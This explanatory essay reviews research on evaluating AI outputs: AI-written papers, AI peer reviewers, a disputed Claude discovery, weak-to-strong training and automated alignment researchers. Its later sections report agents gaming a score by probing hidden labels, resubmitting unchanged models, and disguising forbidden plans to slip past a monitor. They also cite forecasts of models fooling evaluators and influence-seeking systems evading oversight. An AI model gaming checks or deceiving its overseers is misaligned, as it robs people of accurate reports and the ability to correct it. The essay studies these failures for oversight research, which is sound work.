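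One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing hardware.

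The agents themselves surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and request a rewrite of the first versions, which were too obscure to read. The original authors then rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1.

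David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits and that its results did not hold when it added five more. The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so the model could score well just by copying vocabulary. Even taken at face value, the main result showed that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method.

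Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, found a worse problem, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could help. The alarm it recommended instead seemed to repeat earlier work, and the main text and an appendix described it differently.

Nguyen agreed, from his own experience, that the signals the agent tried don't work, so the narrow finding was probably right. The general conclusion didn't follow from it, however, and an evaluator who rewarded the paper for that finding would also have rewarded the bad argument.

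Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because such grading takes experts days. They don't report how many hours the reviewers spent grading, which was in addition to the months the reviewers had already spent on the same questions.

### What other readers might have noticed

A careful reader with scientific training but without that background could have found several of these faults, such as the sweeping conclusion from a handful of failed attempts and the measure that rewards a model for repeating its training text. But only someone who knew the earlier papers could see that the recommended alarm repeated them. Africa also knew that certain kinds of harmful behaviour are hard to produce in a model, so when the agent failed to produce them, he blamed its small, home-made training sets. A newcomer might have taken the failure as evidence that the model was safe.

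The agents' own AI reviewer partly tests whether these faults can be found without inside knowledge of the question, because it saw only the finished paper. It listed many of the same faults, including the hand-picked traits, the circular measure and the generalization from a few signals to all of them. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. But it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers the authors considered clear rejections, and mixed the serious faults with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A more lenient AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

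The original authors' main advantage was therefore knowing which faults mattered most. An agent that receives 30 criticisms that seem equally important can address 25 of them and still have a paper based on the wrong data.

The AI reviewer approved neither bad paper, so its false approval rate, f, looks excellent. Its true approval rate, t, is unknown because it was given no good papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. The human verdicts have a similar limit, since both papers were plainly weak and a strong paper with one subtle error would have been a harder test.

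Ordinary peer review is usually less thorough than this. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021 it sent some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

The original authors had their own biases, however. They knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent had missed the point of his paper. Some of the study's designers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team published the reviews so that others can check them. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when the team repeated the alarm task with it, and they plan further tests with newer models.

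### Forty-five scientists rate the reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked specialists to judge criticisms of research rather than the research. They chose 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the referees' reports. They gave three AI reviewers the original manuscripts and any code and extra files, and asked for up to five criticisms per paper. They also split the human referees' reports into individual criticisms.

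The 45 scientists each assessed papers close to their own subfield. They judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by the evidence. This took 469 hours, or a little over four hours each time a scientist assessed a paper. They also named the best and worst human referee for each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Rated correct, important and well supported |
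|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best referee, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues regard the AI reviewers' limit of five criticisms as a handicap. The limit may also have helped them by discouraging minor points, whereas the human reports averaged almost nine criticisms.

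The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep internal. The AI reviewers also made excessive demands and sometimes said that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude said an air pollution study ignored a known bias, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to correcting it.

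Human referees were more likely to overlook problems with statistics or code. One manuscript described a wireless health patch that took up to 800 measurements per second. Gemini opened the submitted code and found a half-second pause after each measurement, which would allow only about two per second. The scientist who assessed this criticism said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that if the code was correct, the paper's core data was wrong. The files could not show whether the experiments had used that code, but anyone with the patch could check how many measurements it took per second.

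When two people refereed the same paper, only about a quarter of one's criticisms matched any in the other's report. The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more, so adding a second or third AI would bring fewer new criticisms than adding another person.

### Where the specialists reached their limits

Kim and colleagues used the scientists' ratings as ground truth. To check how reliable the ratings were, they had a second scientist rate 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. But the scientists considered most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28.

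If both scientists were equally ready to reject a criticism, these figures imply that each rejected about 11% of them. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about 36% of the time. When the first called it correct, the second rejected it about 8% of the time. A second opinion therefore carried some information about which criticisms were wrong, but much less than 85.8% agreement suggests. (It may still understate how well each scientist tracked the truth, because the other one made mistakes too.)

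Kim and colleagues prefer another measure of agreement, which gives 0.82, because kappa can be low when nearly all ratings are the same. Their measure is reasonable for describing overall agreement, but catching errors depends on the rare rejections, and the scientists often disagreed about those.

The same problem affects attempts to replace the scientists with AI. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with them on correctness 87.9% of the time, but by the calculation above, someone who called every criticism correct without reading it would have agreed with them about 89% of the time. The model's agreement rate therefore doesn't show that it judges correctness as well as another scientist would.

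The scientists' comments explain some of the difficulty. One, assessing a complaint about missing data, wrote, "I did not personally check the repository and the code". That scientist may have lacked time. Another, assessing a statistical objection to a paper about a new brain scanner, wrote, "The AI may be right (I am not a statistics expert)", and called the issue marginal. This is closer to a judgement gap, because an expert on scanners can be a layperson in statistics.

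A third scientist had not repeated a statistical analysis that the AI questioned, but said that researchers in the field generally accept it. Their acceptance is some evidence that the analysis is sound, although they would also accept it if they all shared the same mistake. Sometimes the scientists had different information. One received a paper's full data files and another received empty ones, so they disagreed about whether the data was missing.

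These are a few comments among hundreds, and other scientists checked the code very carefully. One confirmed Gemini's claim that a program for predicting protein interactions had let test data leak into its training, and then found another bug that Gemini had missed. But a research paper can combine biology, statistics and thousands of lines of code, and few people are specialists in all three. A journal can ask a statistician to check the statistics, but somebody still has to judge whether they answer the biological question.

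### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine closely. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART and said its staff had only given the initial instructions and done the laboratory experiments.

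Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026), the team had not published its findings but had shared key parts of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, adds that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and that his group had analysed the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic said its AI had found by itself.

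Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work.

Biologists can test the finding by looking for the repeating DNA in the viral genomes, seeing what the system does inside bacteria, and trying to make it edit a gene. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know what ART does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results interesting but preliminary, and says they demonstrate neither gene editing nor a mechanism.

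In his complaint, Mestre calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own, which makes it more likely that the pattern is real. This agreement is weaker evidence if both groups relied on the same data, because a flaw in the data could have misled both.

No experiment on the viruses can show whether Claude's contribution was as Anthropic describes it. ART would work equally well whether an agent recognised the pattern in the DNA or learned about it from Mestre's drafts. Both sides could also be telling the truth, since Mestre may have found the system first and Claude may have found it later without his help.

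To settle this, investigators would need to know what Anthropic trained Claude on and exactly what instructions it gave the agents, which The Irish Times says Anthropic's scientists did not disclose. An independent auditor could search the training data for Mestre's drafts. The auditor could also ask the model about the system without giving it access to the DNA database, to see whether it knew details that only Mestre's team had written down. Biologists who can judge the enzyme can't run either check, mainly because they lack access, not skill.

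A successful laboratory test can show that ART works, which is mostly what a company that wants to edit genes cares about. A company deciding how much research to leave to AI agents also needs to know whether Claude worked out the finding for itself. If it treats the test as evidence of that too, it could give the agents more independence than their work justifies.

### Waiting for an experiment

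An experiment can expose a false claim even if nobody can find the flaw in the argument for it. Suppose a paper claims that the repeating DNA in ART determines where the system cuts other DNA. A laboratory could change one of the repeats, predict where the cut should move, and check. If the prediction kept failing, that would be strong evidence against the claim, however convincing the paper was. A second laboratory could repeat the work with its own samples and staff to guard against contamination or error in the first.

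Replication cannot show whether an experiment uses a valid measure. The agent that wrote the personality paper supplied a program to reproduce its results, but running it again would produce the same word counts from the same circular measure. A specialist would still have to notice that counting words is a poor way to measure personality. A failed replication also needs interpretation, because the second laboratory may have made the mistake.

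The larger difficulty is that the evidence against a claim can take years to appear. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude, one of the AI reviewers, objected to a 2022 manuscript's claims about a new way of simulating electrons, citing a 2024 analysis that contradicted them. The scientist judging the objection thought it was fine in substance but marked it incorrect because nobody could have known this in 2022. Even the best possible review at the time might have approved the claims, and other researchers could have relied on them for two years.

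AI agents can make this delay more harmful by producing new work faster than laboratories can test it. Anthropic says the agents' 21-hour search would have taken an expert weeks or months, but the agents don't make bacteria grow faster. If replication takes two years and each round of new research takes one, researchers can build two rounds of work on a claim before they learn whether it is true. They can build 24 rounds if each takes a month.

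Errors accumulate along the way. Suppose that 10% of untested claims are false and every new result depends on three of them. About 27% of the new results then rest on at least one false claim. If each of those three claims depends on three others, the result has 12 claims beneath it, and the chance that at least one is false rises to 72%. If laboratories caught four in five false claims before anyone built on them, it would fall to about 23%. (This assumes that errors are unrelated and that every one of them matters, whereas in practice some results survive a mistake in their foundations.)

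Researchers can withdraw a paper that depended on a false claim, but they can't recover the years they spent on it. Other people may also act on the claim. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic's announcement, according to Scripps News, although nobody had shown that ART could edit a gene. If a false claim is medical, doctors might treat patients based on it before anyone corrects it.

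Replication results can also come too late to correct the model that made the claim. A developer can train on reviewers' opinions within days, but may have replaced the model twice by the time a replication fails. The developer could still use the result to train the next model if it had kept a record of which claims the old model made and why reviewers approved them.

Laboratories can limit the damage by first testing the claims that most later work depends on. This would do little to catch a false claim that something can't work, such as the alarm paper's conclusion that no signal from inside the model could help. Researchers who believed it would probably stop looking for such signals, so nobody would run the experiment that could disprove it.

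## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

A supervisor's wrong verdict does less damage if the model trained on it doesn't learn the mistake. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as praise or complaint and gets most of the sarcastic ones wrong. A much larger model then trains on those labels. It has already read many reviews, so it may infer that the labels are meant to separate praise from complaint, and label the sarcastic ones correctly. The hope is that a supervisor only has to show which task she means, because the stronger model already has the skill to do it.

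### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI, using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

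PGR = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's accuracy.

In this example the large model gets 25 out of every 100 questions wrong, 15 more than it would if trained on correct labels. The PGR is the same whether those 15 extra mistakes are scattered across many subjects or all concern drug doses.

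Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confident disagreement |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
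| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training on the answers without the ratings |

On the language tasks, the researchers rewarded the large model for being confident in its own prediction, even when the prediction differed from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. None of the improvements worked on every task.

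The third task had the weakest result and is the closest to RLHF, because it is the task a reward model performs. The answers counted as correct were also people's preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would only have meant that the model predicted approval well.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A model that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 on the preference task and 0.15 on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers.

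Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. Their students had no particular practice at predicting a small language model's outputs, whereas future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people will say. Such a model could learn to predict what its supervisor would approve as easily as what is correct, and predicting approval would fit the labels better.

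They also point out that the large models' training text probably included discussions of similar tasks by people who could do them. Training on weak labels may only have brought out an ability the models had already learned from that text. A skill that no human has might be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they had an old image classifier supervise a newer vision model that had been trained only on unlabelled pictures, and the student still did much better than its supervisor. But they did not train a chatbot against any of their reward models, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot would exploit them.

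*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested human labels on a task that language models do much better than people. Labels from five annotators were right only 53.8% of the time on the training examples. On the test examples, people were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% when given correctly labeled examples, but less when given the human-labeled ones. It also reached 80% with a method that used no human labels and instead searched for a set of answers that were consistent with one another according to the model.

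That method can't replace the supervisor entirely. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, it failed because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. People still have to convey what they want, even if the model is better at achieving it.

### When the labels are wrong in a regular way

Researchers disagree about why a student model can outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several proposed reasons: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training favours simpler rules, or training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that the two models have different knowledge, which would explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%.

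Under all of these explanations, a strong model can still learn its supervisor's systematic errors, because a simple, regular mistake can be easier to learn than the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, since "agree with the user" can predict many ratings at once. The paper proposes telling the model during training how its evaluator goes wrong, then describing an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. This requires someone to know what the evaluator's errors are.

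Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) worked out one case mathematically in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* For example, a teacher might learn to tell cows from camels mainly from pictures of cows in pastures and camels in deserts. It then labels new pictures, some with unusual backgrounds, to train a student. If unusual backgrounds are as common in the new pictures as in the teacher's own, the student will always outperform the teacher given enough labels. If they are rarer or more common, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the mismatch grows.

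The student improved consistently when retrained on the examples it was most confident about, and no one had to mark which backgrounds were unusual. But the theory assumes that the teacher can learn the task and falls short only because it has seen too few examples. An evaluator who can't follow a proof may still misjudge proofs after seeing more of them.

In a different mathematical setting, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three common strategies and finds that none reliably recovers the truth from biased labels. One strategy mixes these labels with data from a related source, but that data has its own bias, and in general no mixture cancels both biases.

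A weak supervisor's accuracy alone does not show whether its labels have helped the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies a simplified student that learns some kinds of pattern and filters out everything else. A supervisor's errors harm this student only if they resemble something it can learn. In one comparison, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

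They also construct two possible worlds with the same questions, supervisors' labels and trained student, where only the true answers differ. Training on a supervisor's labels reduces the average squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one world and increases it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. A developer without any true answers could not tell which world she was in, however many labels she collected or models she trained.

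A small amount of ground truth can help a lot. When several supervisors are available, Li and Cai show that the number of correct answers needed to decide how much to trust each supervisor depends at most on the number of supervisors, and not on the size of the student. In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained large models on weak labels, then used correct answers only to fit a simple readout of the models' internal activity. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for the same readout without the weak-label training and 82% for training the whole model on correct answers. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even where the model's own answers were wrong.

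When specialists can't answer the hard questions, developers can train a model on easy ones and hope that its honesty or accuracy carries over. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach and several that use no labels, on data designed to be difficult for them. Some of the data consisted of true and false public statements from both political sides. The task was to sort the statements by truth, but most methods sorted them by political side. Combining methods helped somewhat, but none was reliable.

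### Agents that look for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training. They gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 two small open models, one with about eight times as many parameters as the other. The larger model had to learn from the smaller one which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agents devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They sent their predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

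Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. They worked many more hours than the two researchers and could invent methods instead of tuning existing ones. They could also submit unlimited predictions, so their best score partly reflects repeated attempts on the same test.

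Some of the methods can be outlined simply. One, which scored 0.93, searched the large model's internal activity for a pattern that might separate better answers from worse ones, and gave more weight to training examples where that pattern matched the small model's label. It then made random changes to the large model and favoured those that left it choosing the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped.

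The agents also found ways to raise the score that nobody had wanted or predicted. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and picked that answer. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

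The best method generalized quite well to other data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

One of the agents' methods improved the result by only half a percentage point when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and that gain could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tried at that scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they did a poor job of drawing out what Sonnet 4 knew, but they also say the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data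 they start with.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, sycophancy, invented claims and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. Each attempt received a combined score on three to five public benchmarks, and the score was zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. The system disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

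For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. The failures became less common but did not disappear.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. On three of the seven failures, the human ideas were easy to beat because none both improved the score and passed the check on general ability.

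The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had random noise of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

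In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, while the released model's training had covered much more than the ten failures. The two models were also close in ability, so the result provides little evidence about much weaker supervisors.

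### Reading the score and reading the method

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of the April study in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that setting the research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". Giving the agents different starting points helped considerably in that study, because without them the agents all settled on similar ideas. In August, however, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

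People in the April study also decided whether a high score counted. The agent that picked the most common answer did get more mathematics problems right, and tricks of this kind worked even on the harder test questions that the researchers had set aside to catch them. But the tricks did not show how to learn from a weak supervisor. A person had to look at the method to see that, because someone who saw only the PGR would have approved it.

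For now, people can follow the agents' methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing solutions would have. They expect the methods to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to be understandable. In the August study, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code.

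The number of methods was already a problem, because the agents produced 1,601. AI monitors, mainly another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, searched the records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but in some it had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. A monitor that shares the agents' blind spots may have missed other cases.

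Somebody also has to judge the score itself. Chen and colleagues validated their benchmarks before using them, and found that improvements from optimising for just one did not carry over to others. On some benchmarks a language model graded the answers, so the score also depended on that model's judgement. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no benchmark for it, and the agents would have nothing to optimise.

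Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the scores as well as the methods. PGR was designed by humans, and anyone who understands fractions can see what it measures and leaves out. If an agent devised a subtler score with a hidden flaw, every method that later agents optimised for that score could inherit the flaw.

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge vaguer work, such as whether a research project is well planned. Nobody has an answer key for that, so nobody could calculate the PGR. Developers would have to choose a method that had scored well on tasks with known answers and trust it to work on these judgments too. They could first test it on past projects with known outcomes, but even a method that did well might fail on projects that experts can't yet assess.

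## What the cases share, and whether correction is lost

The seven cases involve different evaluators with different limitations. Only some cases have an answer key for checking who was right, and in the rest nobody may ever find out.

| Case | Who evaluates | What they mainly lack | Does ground truth arrive later? | Do verdicts train the system? | Signal measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts questioning a model | Lay people and freelancers | Knowledge (time, for the story questions) | Yes, from an answer key | No | In the largest experiment, no more accurate than always agreeing with the model, but confidence rose more for right answers |
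| Evaluators with help from other models | Mostly non-specialists | The source text in debates, knowledge elsewhere | Yes, from an answer key or fact-checkers | Not in most of the experiments | t − f of 0.68 after a debate between people, 0.48 after hearing one adviser |
| Training on approval | Freelancers and programming students, with an automatic imitation of them during training | Time and some skill | Yes, but the training didn't use it | Yes, through the imitation | For programs, about 0.09 bits per verdict before training and 0.01 after |
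| Code review | Developers at one company | Time, and increasingly context | Soon for crashes, late or never for hidden faults | Not reported | None directly, but changes with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21% |
| Machine-written proofs | Mathematicians and Lean | Time, sometimes knowledge | At once with a Lean proof, slowly without | Not reported | Nearly perfect for formal statements, unknown for the rest |
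| AI-produced research | Specialists | Time, and knowledge of neighbouring fields | Sometimes, after years | No | A second scientist agreed with about 36% of the first one's rejections |
| Strong models with weak supervisors | Small models standing in for people | Ability | Yes, researchers hold the correct labels | Yes | Performance gap recovered: about 0.1 on preferences, often above 0.5 on language tasks |

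The judgement gap is clearest in the questions on law, surgery and Lojban, where people had the whole answer and time to research it. Specialists also faced it when a paper used methods from outside their field.

Among the substitute evaluators, Lean comes closest to closing the gap between AI outputs and the evaluators' competence. Critics and quotations close part of it when they reduce the evaluation to a question a non-expert can answer. Dividing the work between people and a model helped only where the model's confidence predicted its errors well. Even with these substitutes, people still had to judge something, if only the formal statement or the tests.

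Only two of the cases used verdicts to train a model, and in both, the verdicts came from an automatic stand-in for human evaluators, though one smaller experiment trained a model directly on people's labels. Researchers therefore know much more about how well people judge than about what a strong model learns from people who judge badly.

### An argument in five steps

The argument that this leads to a loss of correction goes like this:

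1. Human verdicts improve a system only if people approve a larger share of its good outputs than of its bad ones.
2. As systems become more capable, this condition fails for a growing share of their outputs.
3. Training on approval then favours whatever convinces people.
4. Later results, such as failed experiments and customer complaints, don't expose the errors in time.
5. People can still stop the system, but they no longer know what to change.

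The condition on approval rates follows almost directly from arithmetic, and the experiments with faulty checkers support it, but it needs two amendments. First, a good average isn't enough if the errors are systematic, as with the "python" checker. Second, human verdicts aren't the only thing that shapes a system. A strong model may have already learned the right answer, and a proof checker can reward that answer without human judgment. When people's verdicts no longer separate good outputs from bad, those verdicts can't correct the system, but other kinds of correction may continue.

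It is less certain that greater capability makes the problem spread. One automatic checker missed far more errors in the work of stronger models, but that is evidence about a machine, not about people. In his 2024 talk, Leike described an experiment with people in which his team at OpenAI trained a model on primary-school mathematics problems and gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. When the team rewarded the model only for correct answers, people became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones as training went on.

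The team then tried to make the solutions easier to check. They trained a small "verifier" model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, one "prover" to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and another to write incorrect solutions that it would accept. Over successive rounds, people judged the solutions more accurately and in less time, but the model solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting a model think in its own way first and then write a readable solution, which the team had not tried.

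So better answers can be harder to check, but this isn't inevitable if developers are willing to give something up for clarity. Evaluators in the experiment had only 45 seconds per solution, so it is better evidence about haste than about lack of skill. None of the studies followed the same evaluators through several generations of released models, which would test the question directly. In January 2026 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers could still read and understand what models produced. Like others, he expects this to change, but that is a forecast.

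The programming students and Meta's chatbot provide better evidence that training on approval favours outputs that convince people. Even Leike, defending human feedback in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), wrote that "at some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators", though he thought the feedback would be useful for a good while before then. How soon a model learns to fool evaluators depends on whether it finds a trick it can repeat.

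### Errors that come to light too late

The last two steps resemble a forecast in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) of what he thinks would go wrong if developers failed to solve *intent alignment*, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He assumes that AI spreads through the economy fairly gradually, but he expects the same basic problems to occur inside one laboratory if progress is very fast.

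Christiano compares two goals involving a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't rely on trial and error in the same way, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. That person has to understand why their advice would lead to a good outcome. Christiano expects machine learning to make measurable goals, such as winning Bob's vote, much easier to pursue, and goals such as helping him decide only a little easier, so that measurable goals gradually take priority.

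Christiano expects people to set measurable targets that stand in for what they care about, and expects these to work reasonably well at first. A police force, for example, might initially reduce complaints by preventing crime, but later find it easier to hide its failures and intimidate people who complain. For a while, he expects, people will notice such abuses, improve the targets and add restrictions. As the system becomes more complex, these repairs will become too hard for unaided people, who will hand the work to machines that again pursue measurable targets.

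In this story the later results are themselves corrupted. Later observations can usually still expose a flawed experiment, but a complaints figure can't reveal a police failure if the police control who gets to complain. Christiano doubts that everyone would agree at any particular moment that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and well-informed people would have reasonable arguments on both sides.

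The cases are good evidence that correction can be delayed, but not that errors stay hidden until it is too late. Replication in biology can take years, but OpenAI withdrew the manuscripts with the sign error after a day, and users complained about GPT-4o's flattery almost at once. The important factor is how much people build on an error before they find it, which depends on the field. The closest case to Christiano's corrupted results is the agents that worked out hidden labels from their own scores. The researchers caught them because they could read the agents' methods as well as their scores.

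People may also see a bad result in time and still not know what to fix. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* imagines a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that gets only one launch. The product fails, and the worker who made the backup connector can't tell, even with hindsight, whether that part was to blame. Finding out would be a large project of its own. An AI system built by thousands of agents might fail in the same way.

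They could still switch it off or go back to an earlier version, which requires much less understanding than a repair. Leike went further in a 2022 essay and said that researchers should discard any AI-produced alignment research that they can't rigorously evaluate. This policy would preserve people's control, but they would lose every good result they couldn't check. The software company made the opposite choice when it merged about a third of its changes without human review. Christiano expects strong pressure in that direction, because a state that slows down AI would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

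No case has reached the last step, where people can stop a system but have no idea what to change. In the chatbot cases, developers could identify the fault and withdraw the update or change the training. The last step is therefore a forecast, and it will be wrong if people keep enough independent tests to locate the faults.

In the second part of his essay, Christiano also considers people losing the power to stop AI. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour earns it. Anyone trying to weed them out would need to understand more than the systems do, and a careless test would only teach them to pass it. He adds that people who are good at fixing small failures might never get a medium-sized warning. Eventually a military leader might give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. The judgement gap alone can't cause a loss this bad,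 which requires both systems that pursue influence and evaluators who can't see that they do.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

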